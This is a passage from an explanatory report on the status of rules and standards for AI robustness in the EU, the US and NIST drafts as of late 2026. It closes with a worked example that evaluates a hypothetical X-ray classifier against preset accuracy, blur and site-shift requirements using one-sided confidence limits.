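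These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that an amending law postponed them, partly because standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. If a system meets a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding requirements. The only such standard so far covers quality management.

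The European standard on robustness has had to start again as a separate project. An earlier draft, listed in the Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), covered both accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of EN 18229. By July 2026, Part 2 had become a standard on transparency, according to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). The German standards institute's page for *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN) lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on both accuracy, as Part 4, and robustness, as Part 5. A developer preparing for Article 15 can use the ISO/IEC draft as a guide to good practice, but following it does not give a presumption of compliance.

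In the US, the FDA has not finalised its main guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers their whole life cycle and applications to market them. The final version is on the agency's B-list of planned guidance, which is for lower-priority documents. The FDA has finalised its guidance on later changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Retesting after changes is therefore part of the original approval, with criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance.

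NIST's documents are voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and suitably qualified claims. The draft states that it focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to robustness, according to Princeton researchers who quoted it and urged NIST to widen the scope. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and the document is still a draft.

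An international guide published in July 2026 by NAAIMES, a network of government AI bodies, also leaves the decision about thresholds open. It sets out practices for automated evaluations but does not cover how to interpret the results (NAAIMES, 2026). For problems specific to testing agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and to Rabanser and colleagues' work on reliability.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a broader draft, AI 200-2, in August. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out four stages in which an organisation turns its objectives into "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The blur test could be one Event for the X-ray classifier. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, welcomes the decision to begin with objectives, because organisations can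 become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force | Main bearing on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding for high-risk systems | Requires an appropriate level throughout the life cycle |
| EN 18229-5 | Project began in August 2026 | Could give a presumption of compliance if harmonised | Not yet settled |
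| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed | Voluntary | Thresholds, data and documentation |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Life cycle guidance not final, change plan guidance final | Recommendations | Testing before release and after planned changes |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft | Voluntary | Running and reporting benchmark tests |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Initial public draft | Voluntary | Designing tests around objectives |

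None of these documents specifies how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The developer has to choose a margin and defend it, so the written reasons for that choice matter as much as the test.

### Results for the X-ray classifier

Suppose the testers fixed seven requirements in advance and decided that the classifier had to meet all of them. The limits below are one-sided 95% limits, upper ones for drops and failure rates and lower ones for everything else:

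| Check | Requirement | Result | 95% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | At least 92% | 1,880 of 2,000 (94.0%) | 93.1% | Met |
| Sensitivity | At least 85% | 360 of 400 (90.0%) | 87.3% | Met |
| Specificity | At least 92% | 1,520 of 1,600 (95.0%) | 94.0% | Met |
| Images without a result | Below 0.5% | 0 of 2,000 | 0.15% | Met |
| Drop under level 2 blur | Below 3.5 points | 3.0 points (100 lost, 40 gained) | 4.0 points | Inconclusive |
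| Accuracy, portable images | At least 90% | 70 of 100 (70.0%) | 62.0% | Not met |
| Drop at the new hospital | Below 5 points | 10.2 points (94.0% to 83.8%) | 12.3 points | Not met |

A reader also needs to know the model version, where and when the images were taken, who labelled them, how the testers produced the blur, and how often anyone had used the test set before.

The verdict on blur differs from the last two because the data are compatible with a true drop on either side of the margin, and more images could show which. More data of the same kind would be very unlikely to change the other two verdicts, because the one-sided upper limit for accuracy on portable images is only 77% and the lower limit for the drop at the new hospital is 8.1 points. Under the ISO/IEC draft's rule, the classifier would have passed on blur as well.

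The developers could exclude portable images from the domain of use. Accuracy on the other 1,900 images was 95.3%, with a lower limit of 94.4%. At the new hospital, accuracy on the 700 images from other scanners was 94.0%. This drop of 1.3 points has an upper limit of about 2.9, so the restricted classifier would meet the 5-point requirement there. But the developers would be choosing this restriction because of the results, so they should confirm it on new images from both hospitals and repeat the blur test without portable images.

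The classifier has not passed validation. The table shows, with 95% confidence for each figure, that it is at least 93.1% accurate, detects at least 87.3% of disease cases, and correctly clears at least 94.0% of disease-free images. These figures apply only to images from the original hospital, with the same mix of patients and scanners as the test set. The testers have not shown that the classifier is robust to level 2 blur, and it does not meet the requirements for portable images or for the new hospital.
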